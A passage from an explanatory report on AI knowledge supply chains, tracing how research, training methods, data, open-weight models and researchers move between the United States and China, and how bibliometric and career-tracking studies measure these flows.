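# Knowledge supply chains in artificial intelligence: how research, data and talent cross borders and where they are vulnerable

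## What crosses borders: research, people, data and models

An AI knowledge supply chain is the sequence of research, people, data and models that an AI system or a country's AI capacity depends on. It usually runs through several countries, some of them rivals. For example, a company in one country may train a model on text from around the world, using a method developed in a second country, and its founder may have earned a doctorate in a third.

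The phrase "knowledge supply chain" comes from NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), a study by the National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia. The institute treated leading AI researchers as a supply, traced where they trained and went to work, and concluded that the United States and its allies lagged China. Other scholars have since applied the approach to citations in US patents, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) apply it to organisations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They also point out that the "chain" is more precisely a network, since its links branch and sometimes loop back. The supply of chips and energy is a separate subject, although Brackett (2026) groups semiconductors, raw materials, data and models together in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank.

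### One model traced back to its inputs

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool, Cursor. Composer 2 reads code, edits files and runs commands to complete tasks that programmers give it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared possible starting models on its own tests of coding knowledge and on how efficiently it could serve them to customers, and chose Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. It trained that model further on a large dataset made up mostly of code, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. For the reinforcement learning, the team drew on GRPO, a method published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and followed other researchers in removing a term that biased the length of the model's answers.

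Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. It confirmed that it had used Kimi after users spotted references to the model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model. That share is a weak measure of dependence, because Cursor built everything it added on top of the base model.

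Moonshot also borrowed from other developers. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model built on the company's earlier text model, Kimi K2, with an image-reading component developed from SigLIP-SO-400M, a model Google had released. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the earlier model, whose design follows DeepSeek-V3. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many specialised sub-networks but use only a few for each piece of text. Moonshot kept DeepSeek's 61 layers and attention mechanism, raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers during training, was a modified version of Muon, which came out of an open competition in the United States.

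So three steps back from an American product lie a Chinese base model, an American image model, a Chinese architecture and an American algorithm.

### The four carriers

Universities, company laboratories and individuals all publish research. The training method Muon shows how informally that research can cross borders. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had put a small training program online and challenged others to make the training more efficient. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) recounts that Keller Jordan and others wrote Muon as a branch of that public code. The Chinese company Moonshot cites the personal web page of Jordan, who now works at OpenAI, as its reference for Muon. A company can keep a method secret, and a government can require review before publication, but both have to act before the author posts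 the method, because it can't be withdrawn afterwards.

People cross borders more slowly, and governments have more ways to stop them. They train at universities, often taking a first degree in one country and a doctorate in another. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and did internships at Meta and Google Brain, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile the Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). Two friends from Tsinghua became his co-founders. The papers he wrote as a doctoral student, including Transformer-XL and XLNet, remained available to everybody, but he took his experience with him.

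American companies also recruit researchers who have crossed borders. When Meta named 11 researchers for its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries and seven were from China, as Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. A refused visa or an exit ban, which is an order against leaving a country, stops a researcher from crossing a border. A researcher's own preference, which no government controls, can also prevent a move. Zhilin Yang of Moonshot AI had a job offer from Apple, as Combs (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*.

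Data comes from people who write web pages, programmers who publish code, firms that pay annotators to label examples and, increasingly, other models. It crosses borders by download, automated collection or purchase. Websites can block collectors, copyright holders can sue, and privacy or data-export laws can forbid a transfer. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. It translated mathematical material from other languages into English to add variety. It also had a model rewrite existing text, and for mathematics it used a method from the open project SwallowMath.

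A lab can stretch a limited supply of text from its data suppliers by rewriting it. The Kimi Team tested this on an early version of K2. Training on ten passes over the original text gave 23.76 percent correct on a test of short factual questions, while one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.94 percent. The facts still have to come from somewhere, and outsiders often cannot trace their origin. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists K2.5's training data as undisclosed.

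Finished models cross borders in two forms. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, and anyone can download and run them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, sells answers over the internet, and can shut a customer's account at any moment. Open weights are harder to cut off once they are published. Moonshot could withhold its next model, or a government could forbid companies to use the current one, K2.5, but copies of it are already on other people's machines.

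Knowledge can still spread through a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly distilling its Claude models, and Beijing calls such claims "groundless", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*. If the accusation is right, Moonshot drew on American models in a way that its technical reports do not show.

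### Written and tacit knowledge

Papers, code and weights are written knowledge, and anyone who has the file has all of it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry and pass on by working together. It includes which settings to try first, what a healthy training run looks like, and which published claims fail at larger scale.

The Muon training algorithm shows how one team's experience can become public knowledge. The algorithm was already public, but when Moonshot tried it on a model of 53 billion parameters, the attention logits (the scores that govern how strongly one piece of text influences another) soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable. The team's solution, QK-Clip, tracks the largest score, *S*, in each attention head. Whenever *S* exceeds a limit τ, the procedure computes γ = τ/*S* and, in the simplest case, multiplies each of the two weight matrices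 that produce the score by √γ, which multiplies the score by γ. With τ set at 100, Kimi K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its error. A rival with only the original description of Muon would have met the same problem and had to develop its own solution. Moonshot then published QK-Clip, which made it available to other teams.

Most such experience never gets written down. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without using the original code, and succeeded with a little under two thirds. Some of the failures may be due to wrong results rather than missing know-how. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) gives missing data, missing code and the sensitivity of training to small changes in conditions as further reasons why many papers cannot be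 repeated even in principle.

*A City upon a Hill* (2021) repeated all of a software-engineering experiment except the statistical analysis. Even so, the researchers could not be sure of repeating the next one without the original experimenters. They had learned that general questions about method were not enough, so they went back to interview the experimenters about particular experiments.

Can AI recover what papers leave out? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system that tries. They start from three kinds of tacit knowledge that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished, and give each a practical test:

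- Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work. An AI agent can recover it from the code of the papers they cite.
- Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the work. The agent approximates it by running its own version, reading the errors and trying again.
- Collective knowledge is the habits of a whole field, which the agent infers from many related implementations.

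On 40 recent papers, the system's code came within 10.04 percent, on average, of the official code's performance. That progress weakens any policy that relies on papers being hard to use. But the definition of "tacit" favours the system, because it counts only decisions the agent could settle with all three kinds of help and leaves out those it could not. The method also needs neighbouring papers with public code and experiments small enough to run repeatedly. Trillion-parameter training runs have few such papers and can rarely be repeated.

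People are probably still the main carriers of know-how for the largest models. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects famous researchers and founders to keep moving between China and the United States, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder to do so. Li said the "tacit layer" of knowledge stops moving.

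### Dependence, vulnerability and chokepoint

A dependence is reliance on an input that someone else supplies, such as Composer 2's reliance on Kimi K2.5. Losing access to Moonshot's later models would hurt Cursor only until it found another base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company is already training new models from scratch.

A vulnerability is a dependence that somebody could cut or corrupt and that the user could not replace quickly at an acceptable cost. A laboratory that recruits as Meta did in 2025 is vulnerable if a change in visa rules or a wave of exit bans could stop experienced researchers from arriving, because training replacements at home takes years. Even a dependence that nobody can cut may be open to corruption. Nobody can take K2.5's weights away from Cursor, but a flaw that a supplier had hidden in them would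 be in every copy.

A chokepoint is a supplier or channel through which so much passes that whoever controls it can block the flow or watch it. The idea owes most to *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). The paper argues that global networks tend to grow hubs, because newcomers join where others already are, and that a state with authority over a hub can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everyone.

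A state can have one of the two powers without the other. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, gave the United States and its allies both. Farrell and Newman found that, for internet traffic, Washington could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for ordering other countries off the network. A state therefore needs legal power over a hub's owner as well as a hub on its territory.

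Farrell and Newman are responding to earlier work on interdependence by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected such advantages to fade as more hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman don't apply their argument to goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Openly shared AI knowledge falls somewhere between those goods and networks that depend on a few hubs, because a few sites distribute most of it but any user can keep a copy.

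### The main hosts of open AI knowledge

Most of those sites are American. The main preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, is arXiv, which grew at Cornell University in New York State. Moonshot and Cursor posted their technical reports there. The leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are held in different countries, but US non-profits run them. GitHub, the largest host of public code, is based in San Francisco and owned by Microsoft. Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, is based in New York.

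American sites host a lot of Chinese work. Brackett notes that Chinese models overtook American ones in Hugging Face downloads in 2025. China also has its own hosts, including Gitee for code and Alibaba's ModelScope for models, and the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope. An order to remove Chinese models from Hugging Face would therefore inconvenience their users without ending the supply. Anyone with access to the download records could still learn a lot about who was using which model. Conferences are harder to duplicate, because researchers attend for their peers' judgement and company as well as the papers.

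## How to trace AI research across borders

A research paper lists its authors, usually their employers, and the earlier work it draws on. Bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting papers, authors, affiliations and citations, uses these details to find which countries produce AI research, which work together and whose results each relies on. The analyst chooses a set of papers, decides which are about AI, assigns them to countries and then counts. These choices affect the results so much that two recent analyses of the same database put China's share of AI papers at 18 and 36 percent.

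### Choosing the papers

The quickest method is to take one year of papers from a leading conference. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to KrASIA. Reviewers have already rejected most of the weaker work, the accepted papers are public, and one person can check a sample by hand.

A single conference doesn't reliably represent a whole field, because researchers change where they publish. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) traced 63,000 papers on language processing across 23 conferences and journals, and confirmed that researchers were moving from specialist conferences to general ones such as NeurIPS. A country with many language researchers could therefore climb the NeurIPS rankings without doing any more research. A country could also fall in the rankings if its researchers boycotted the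 conference, as Chinese professional bodies urged in 2026 after a dispute over US sanctions, according to The Wire China. A real trend in a country's research should also appear at ICML and ICLR.

The alternative is to use a database, which covers far more than the leading conferences, but the analyst then has to pick out the AI papers, and there is no agreed way to do this. For the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI used a program that sorts computer-science papers into 15,000 topics by title and abstract, and counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gives 60,000 for the same year, based on the company's own database, Dimensions. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 245 million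 research works, and counted only papers that OpenAlex had tagged "AI" or "machine learning". This rule left out computer-vision papers that had neither tag, so it could undercount papers from a country that specialises in computer vision.

Language also complicates the study of Chinese research. The AI Index covers only English-language publications, but *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that OpenAlex had wrongly labelled a large proportion of Chinese-language papers from before 2016 as English. Filtering for English therefore includes many Chinese-language papers in the early years and fewer later, which would make China's research output appear to grow more slowly than it did.

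### Assigning papers to countries

Analysts normally assign a paper to a country by the address of the institution where an author works, regardless of the author's nationality. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford therefore counts as American, and tracking the student's career requires other data.

Suppose a paper has five authors. Three work in China, one works in the United States, and one has posts in both countries. Whole counting gives each country on the paper a credit of 1. Fractional counting divides a single credit equally among the authors, 0.2 each, and splits the share of the author with two posts equally between the two countries. China therefore gets 0.7, which is 0.6 from the three authors who work only there and 0.1 from the author with two posts. The United States gets 0.3, which is 0.2 from the author who works only there and 0.1 from the author with two posts.

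| Rule | China | United States | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | Whether a country took part |
| Fractional, by author | 0.7 | 0.3 | Contribution, if all authors did equal work |
| Fractional, by country | 0.5 | 0.5 | Contribution, if both countries did equal work |
| First author | 1 | 0 | Who did most of the work, by convention |
| Last author | 0 | 1 | Who led the laboratory, by convention |

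*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) documents many more counting rules. Most studies use whole counting, although it counts a paper shared by two countries twice, so the totals for all countries add up to more than the number of papers in the world. Fractional counting avoids this but assumes that everyone contributed equally. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) defends that assumption for large sets of papers. It will overstate a country's part in some papers and understate it in others, and the errors should roughly cancel.

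The rule visibly affects real rankings. According to *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024), authors in the United States contributed to 45 percent of highly cited AI articles but were first authors of only 35 percent. The figures for China were 16 and 12 percent.

No counting rule fully solves the problem of the fourth author. If that researcher had written the paper alone, whole counting would still have classed it as a US-Chinese collaboration. Fractional counting would depend on whether OpenAlex had recorded both of the researcher's posts, which Hung notes it may not do consistently.

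Companies with laboratories in several countries also make research harder to trace. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) mapped 73,501 papers on language processing using the institutions and countries listed at the top of each paper, but only 38.5 percent of the affiliations included a country. The researchers merged company laboratories into their parent brands (DeepMind into Google, for example), then filled in the missing countries from a registry of research organisations. A method like this will probably count a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American if the paper lists only the company's name.

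The largest errors come from papers with no recorded affiliation. Using OpenAlex, Stanford HAI put China's share of AI publications in 2024 at 17.8 percent and the American share at 7.3 percent. Hung used the same database and put China's share in 2025 at nearly 36 percent. Stanford HAI's total included papers of unknown country, which made up 39.3 percent of it. Excluding them raises China's share to about 29 percent and the American share to about 12 percent. Hung calculated shares only from papers with a known affiliation, roughly 51 percent of the AI papers in OpenAlex. Differences in year, definition and counting rule presumably explain the rest of the gap.

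Missing affiliations can also produce false trends. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, when the share of papers with unknown affiliations jumped. Stanford HAI attributes the jump to changes in the database's records, so some of the fall may come from American papers whose affiliations are missing. For Chinese papers from CNKI, a Chinese database, OpenAlex sometimes kept only the first author, which makes an international joint paper look purely Chinese.

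A second database is a useful but imperfect check. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined articles on which OpenAlex and its commercial rival Scopus disagreed, and found errors in both. The two databases gave similar comparisons between institutions, but absolute numbers were less reliable. An analyst can have more confidence in China's publication lead over the United States than in any particular figure for its size.

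### Measuring output

AI World, a European project that maps the AI industry, analysed the papers at NeurIPS 2025. It found that China had moved ahead of the United States and that Tsinghua University had taken first place from Google, The Wire China reported. Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came third and fourth. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the analysis covered all accepted papers and counted every institution listed on each one, so an author with posts at a university and a company added both to the count. It also notes that such authors are becoming more common. The previous year's assessment had focused mainly on papers selected for talks or special attention. If the claim that Tsinghua replaced Google rests on a comparison with that assessment, part of the change may come from counting a wider set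 of papers.

None of this measures quality. Analysts usually use citations as a proxy, and their results depend on how highly cited a paper must be to count. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) that the United States produced 25 percent of AI papers from 2000 to 2021 but 44 percent of the most-cited 1 percent. China produced 18 percent of all papers and 11 percent of the most-cited 1 percent. The gap has since narrowed or closed. Hung found that China now has the largest share of high-impact papers, though the United States still leads in Stanford HAI's much smaller list of each year's 100 most-cited papers. Authors in the United States contributed to 46 of the 100 papers for 2024 and authors in China to 41, compared with 64 and 33 for 2021.

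Citations are themselves partly a measure of quantity, since a larger research community contains more people to do the citing.

Bibliometrics also misses research that companies don't publish. Companies had only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier. Yet they produced more than 90 percent of the 2025 models on the list of notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI compiles and Stanford HAI uses. The United States had 50 models on that list and China 30, although China leads in publications. Hung suggests that the American share of papers has fallen partly because researchers have moved from universities to companies whose work is less likely to reach the database. Using publication counts to measure national capacity would therefore underestimate the United States, probably by more each year as companies publish less.

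### Measuring joint authorship

In *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, WIRED counted NeurIPS papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions, finding 134 of 4,497 in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The number rose while the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, so a writer could truthfully report either a rise or a fall. Two years of data from one conference are not enough to establish a trend.

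Longer data series show that US-Chinese research collaboration is past its peak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in Web of Science, a commercial database. Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, told The Wire China that joint US-Chinese work peaked in 2019. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reports the same peak across 74 critical technologies. It found that American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and slightly more than a quarter in 2024, the last year of its data. Both studies drew on Web of Science, so they are not fully independent. ASPI attributes the decline partly to security policies that the United States and its allies adopted around the time of the peak, but the pandemic closed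 borders only months later, and timing alone cannot separate the effects of the policies from those of the pandemic.

ASPI also corrected for the growth of research as a whole. It gave each joint paper a weight that shrinks as authors from other countries join, added up the weights for a year to get *C*, and divided by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output, *R*:

$$I(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

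Collaboration intensity measures two countries' joint work relative to their total output. If joint work doubles while each country's output triples, collaboration intensity falls by a third. By this measure, US-Chinese collaboration has moved back towards its 2005 level.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the links between countries with what chance would produce, using 1.99 million AI papers from OpenAlex published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, the researchers generated random networks in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partners and its real total of joint papers. They then measured how many standard deviations the real number of joint papers between two countries lay above or below the random average. This comparison is useful because raw counts can hide how important a partner is to a small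 country. In 2021, Tunisia wrote only 52 papers with France while Italy wrote 198, but French partners accounted for 15 percent of Tunisia's joint work and 5 percent of Italy's.

Between 2000 and 2021, the number of joint US-Chinese papers grew, but it fell further below the number expected by chance. A score that compares the two numbers can drift simply because they get bigger. When Gallo and colleagues corrected for this, the divergence was stronger.

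Digital Science calls China the Western world's leading collaborator on AI, while other researchers describe China and the United States as pulling apart. Both can be true because the two countries produce so much research that even a weak preference for working with each other yields many joint papers.

Other countries' research ties have shifted in different directions. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, India and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States. This is surprising because several of them are American allies, and it suggests that diplomatic ties are not a reliable guide to research ties.

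A joint paper also doesn't show who led the work. Wu, Esposito and Evans used machine learning to identify the authors who conceived, designed or supervised the research in nearly 6 million papers from all fields with co-authors in two countries. Their results, summarised in *China Is Closing in on the U.S. in Leading International Science* (SCCEI China Briefs, 2026), show that among leaders of US-Chinese teams, the share working in China rose from 30 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2023.

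### Do joint papers have more impact?

AlShebli and colleagues studied what the two countries gain from working together, using records of more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author and called it joint if a co-author worked in the other country. Joint papers tend to have larger teams, and those led from China more often come from top institutions, so comparing citations directly would be unfair. The researchers therefore matched each joint paper with papers that had the same year, team size and last-author institution, and counted citations over two years.

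Chinese-led papers with American co-authors were cited more than matched papers without them throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference to citations in the first decade but was associated with more citations in the last five years. The result held when the researchers compared papers with the same last author, and when they counted citations over five years. Joint papers were also accepted at the top five AI conferences at a higher rate.

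That is good evidence that joint papers receive more citations, but much weaker evidence that collaboration is the reason. Matching makes papers alike only in what the researchers measured, and they had no measure of how promising an idea was at the start. Scientists may well save their best ideas for a partnership that requires late-night calls and extra paperwork. The co-author abroad may also be unusually able, in which case an equally able colleague in the same department might have helped as much.

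Joint papers also have an advantage because researchers in two countries know their authors. AlShebli and colleagues tested for this by leaving out citations from the lead country, and the pattern held, but they still counted citations from the partner's country, where the co-author's colleagues work. To show cause, a study would need something that created or broke up partnerships regardless of the research's quality.

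Even if collaboration does raise impact, China's partner need not be the United States, since China's joint papers with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada had more impact than those with American partners. The United States' joint papers had the most impact when the partner was China. AlShebli and colleagues cautiously infer that the United States may have more to lose from a separation. Their data end in 2021, before large language models came to dominate much of the field.

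### Who cites whom

Citations can trace an idea between people who have never met. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) examined ten years of NeurIPS papers and concluded that American and Chinese researchers neglected each other's work. Chinese papers made up 34 percent of the dataset but received 9 percent of American citations, while American papers made up 60 percent and received 34 percent of Chinese citations.

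American papers probably neglect Chinese work less than those numbers imply. Zhao and colleagues began with 9,460 papers and kept 1,792, having dropped papers whose authors they could not place, papers from multinational companies and papers with authors in more than one region. Chinese papers made up a far larger share of this sample than of the conference itself, where Chinese institutions had 13.6 percent of papers in 2020. Against that figure, the 9 percent of American citations that went to Chinese work looks like a much smaller shortfall, especially as many of the cited works dated from years when China published less. Chinese papers cited American work more than Chinese work, which received 21 percent of their citations. For a study of dependence, that matters more than whether they cited American work as often as chance would predict.

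Later studies with far more data confirm that the relationship is lopsided. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 million papers from all fields, published from 2000 to 2022, and estimated each country's preferences after allowing for distance and volume of research. Authors in China and the United States strongly preferred to cite work from their own country. Chinese authors also clearly favoured American papers, while American authors showed almost no preference for Chinese ones. Other countries also cited China less than the model predicted, although the shortfall has shrunk.

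More than half of all citations to Chinese papers come from China, and a common suspicion is that Chinese researchers inflate their standing by citing one another. But a country that writes a large part of the world's papers will also supply a large part of the world's citations. To test how much of the domestic share follows from size alone, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, took 45 million papers from Web of Science and shuffled the citations at random, keeping the publication years, the length of each reference list and the number of citations each paper received. Dividing the real domestic share by the shuffled one measures home bias. If 54 percent of a country's citations came from home and shuffling gave 45 percent, the ratio would be 1.2.

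Every major country had a ratio above 1. China's ratio for citations received was comparatively low and has been falling, so most of the suspicion seems misplaced. Deng and colleagues assigned each paper only to its first author's country, which makes the result less clear for international collaborations. They point out that a ratio above 1 does not necessarily mean favouritism, because researchers in a country that leads a field have good reason to cite work from their own country.

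Patent citations show a similar reliance on American work at a stage closer to commercial use. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents cite American AI patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do.

A citation only indicates that an author knew of a work and chose to mention it, not that the research would have failed without it. Citation counts also miss some real influences. For Muon, the American training algorithm behind Kimi K2, Moonshot cited a personal web page, which a count of citations between papers would miss.

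Counting the models that researchers use comes closer to measuring dependence. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were a key element in 106 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and that 292 featured the transformer, the design from Google that underlies nearly all language models. The second figure must understate reliance, because authors seldom mention that a language model is a transformer. Counts of named models can be too high, because a paper may mention Llama or Alibaba's Qwen only to describe somebody else's experiment. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) therefore classified each mention by whether the authors had used the model in their own study.

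## How to trace where AI researchers train and work

To trace the knowledge that people carry, an analyst has to find out where a paper's authors studied and where they went next, because the addresses on the paper do not show this. Kaiming He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, then co-wrote the ResNet paper, by *Nature*'s count the most cited research of this century, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He now has a tenured post at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An analyst could credit his career to mainland China, Hong Kong or the United States.

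Estimates of where AI researchers train and work depend on whom the analyst includes, how they decide where each person comes from, and whether they look at a single moment, count each year's moves or follow one group over time. Because of these choices, one study can find that 87 percent of leading Chinese AI researchers in America stayed there, while another can find that 70 percent of the internationally mobile researchers behind DeepSeek's models ended up in China.

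### Whom to include

The Global AI Talent Tracker has the longest series of figures. MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025, built it from a sample of authors at NeurIPS 2019 and repeated it for NeurIPS 2022. According to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), the 2019 sample covered 675 researchers and recorded where each earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked. Matt Sheehan had helped build the tracker.

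Two organisations have since extended the series to NeurIPS 2025. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) sampled 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The table gives percentages. The 2022 figure for American first degrees comes from press coverage that OODA Loop reproduced.

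| | Tracker, 2019 | Tracker, 2022 | The Economist, 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 46 | 51 | 57 |
| First degree in the US | 20 | 18 | 12 | 13 |
| Working in China | 11 | 27 or 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Working in the US | 59 | 42 or 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Working in China, of those with a Chinese first degree | 37 | 57 or 58 | 68 | 69 |

Some cells for 2022 hold two numbers because later writers report different figures from the same tracker. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share of workplaces at 42 percent, and Ma and Yang put it at 46. A change of three or four points between editions is therefore weak evidence of a real shift, but the large changes appear in every version.

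The two 2025 studies differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who began in China. Chance could explain part of that gap. Co-authors often trained in the same place, so a sample of 4,000 authors from 600 papers gives a less precise estimate than 4,000 authors picked one by one. In the worst case, where everyone on a paper shares a background, the sample would be only as precise as one of 600 authors picked individually. Its estimate of 51 percent could then be off by about four points either way, which is not enough to reach the other study's 57 percent.

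The rest probably comes from who got into each sample. Sampling papers rather than people gives extra weight to authors who write many papers. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the Carnegie team used career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions. The team processed these with AI coding tools and human checks. The people it traced had full histories from first degree to current employer. If graduates of Chinese universities fill in their profiles more thoroughly than others, 57 percent is too high. Even a modest difference would matter. If 47 percent of the authors outside the sample had started in China, the true figure would be 51 percent.

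Counts based on NeurIPS papers may overstate China's share of top AI talent. According to The Economist, Chinese academics often need papers at a top conference to win promotion, while much of America's best talent now works in secretive companies. The newspaper also found that 15 percent of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution. That group included marketing and design staff, so the figure for researchers alone could be quite different. NeurIPS has also grown severalfold and accepts a larger share of submissions, about a quarter in 2025 compared with a fifth in 2019. The later group of authors in the trackers' comparison is therefore less select than the earlier one.

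NSDPI took a wider sample, everyone who had published in one of fifteen top AI research venues, so its results depend less on which conference researchers prefer. It found that the United States trained about 30 percent of these researchers until 2016 but has trained less than 20 percent since 2020. Of the 36 leading countries for AI research, only China trained a growing share at home.

The broadest counts include everybody who publishes on AI. 凤凰网 reports that Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes another count that gives China almost the same number, 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. But it presents China as catching up with the United States, which could not be true if the United States had only 14,000. The two counts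 must define an American AI researcher very differently, and neither is much use for comparing the countries until somebody reconciles them. Students make up 47 percent of China's total in Digital Science's data and about 30 percent in the West, so part of China's lead consists of people who have not yet chosen a career or a country to work in.

An analyst who wants to know how a laboratory acquired its skills should start with the author lists on its papers. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), studied the 356 people named on DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest of which covers its V4 model of April 2026. They found career records for 271 people, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among all 356, the share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on how many of the 85 people without records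 had purely Chinese careers. An earlier version of the study, from April 2025, covered 223 people on five papers.

### How to judge where someone comes from

The trackers use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough stand-in for nationality, because it is easy to find and most people take a first degree where they grew up. Some of the best-known researchers in the field are exceptions. Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on the ImageNet image dataset, grew up in Sichuan and took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American. The measure will miss more Chinese researchers if more of them go abroad for their first degree.

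Other researchers classify people by ethnicity. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in all fields that counted as a returnee any "ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China". That definition includes a scientist who returns from London and one born in California who moves to Shanghai for the first time. The count therefore can't measure the exodus from the United States that the headline describes.

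Affiliations record short stays as well as long ones. The Economist reports that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. Yet Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The findings may differ because the two groups are not identical or because some records are incomplete. They may also differ because some researchers studied only in China and then worked briefly at a foreign laboratory, and a stay of even six months might matter more than the degree for tracing tacit knowledge.

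### A snapshot, a yearly flow or one group over time

A snapshot compares where people are at one moment with where they started. For example, the Carnegie team found that 69 percent of the researchers China educated now work there, and calls this China's retention rate. The term is a little misleading, because the 69 percent includes people who left and came back. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who returned to Beijing after his American doctorate, is counted the same way as a colleague who never left.

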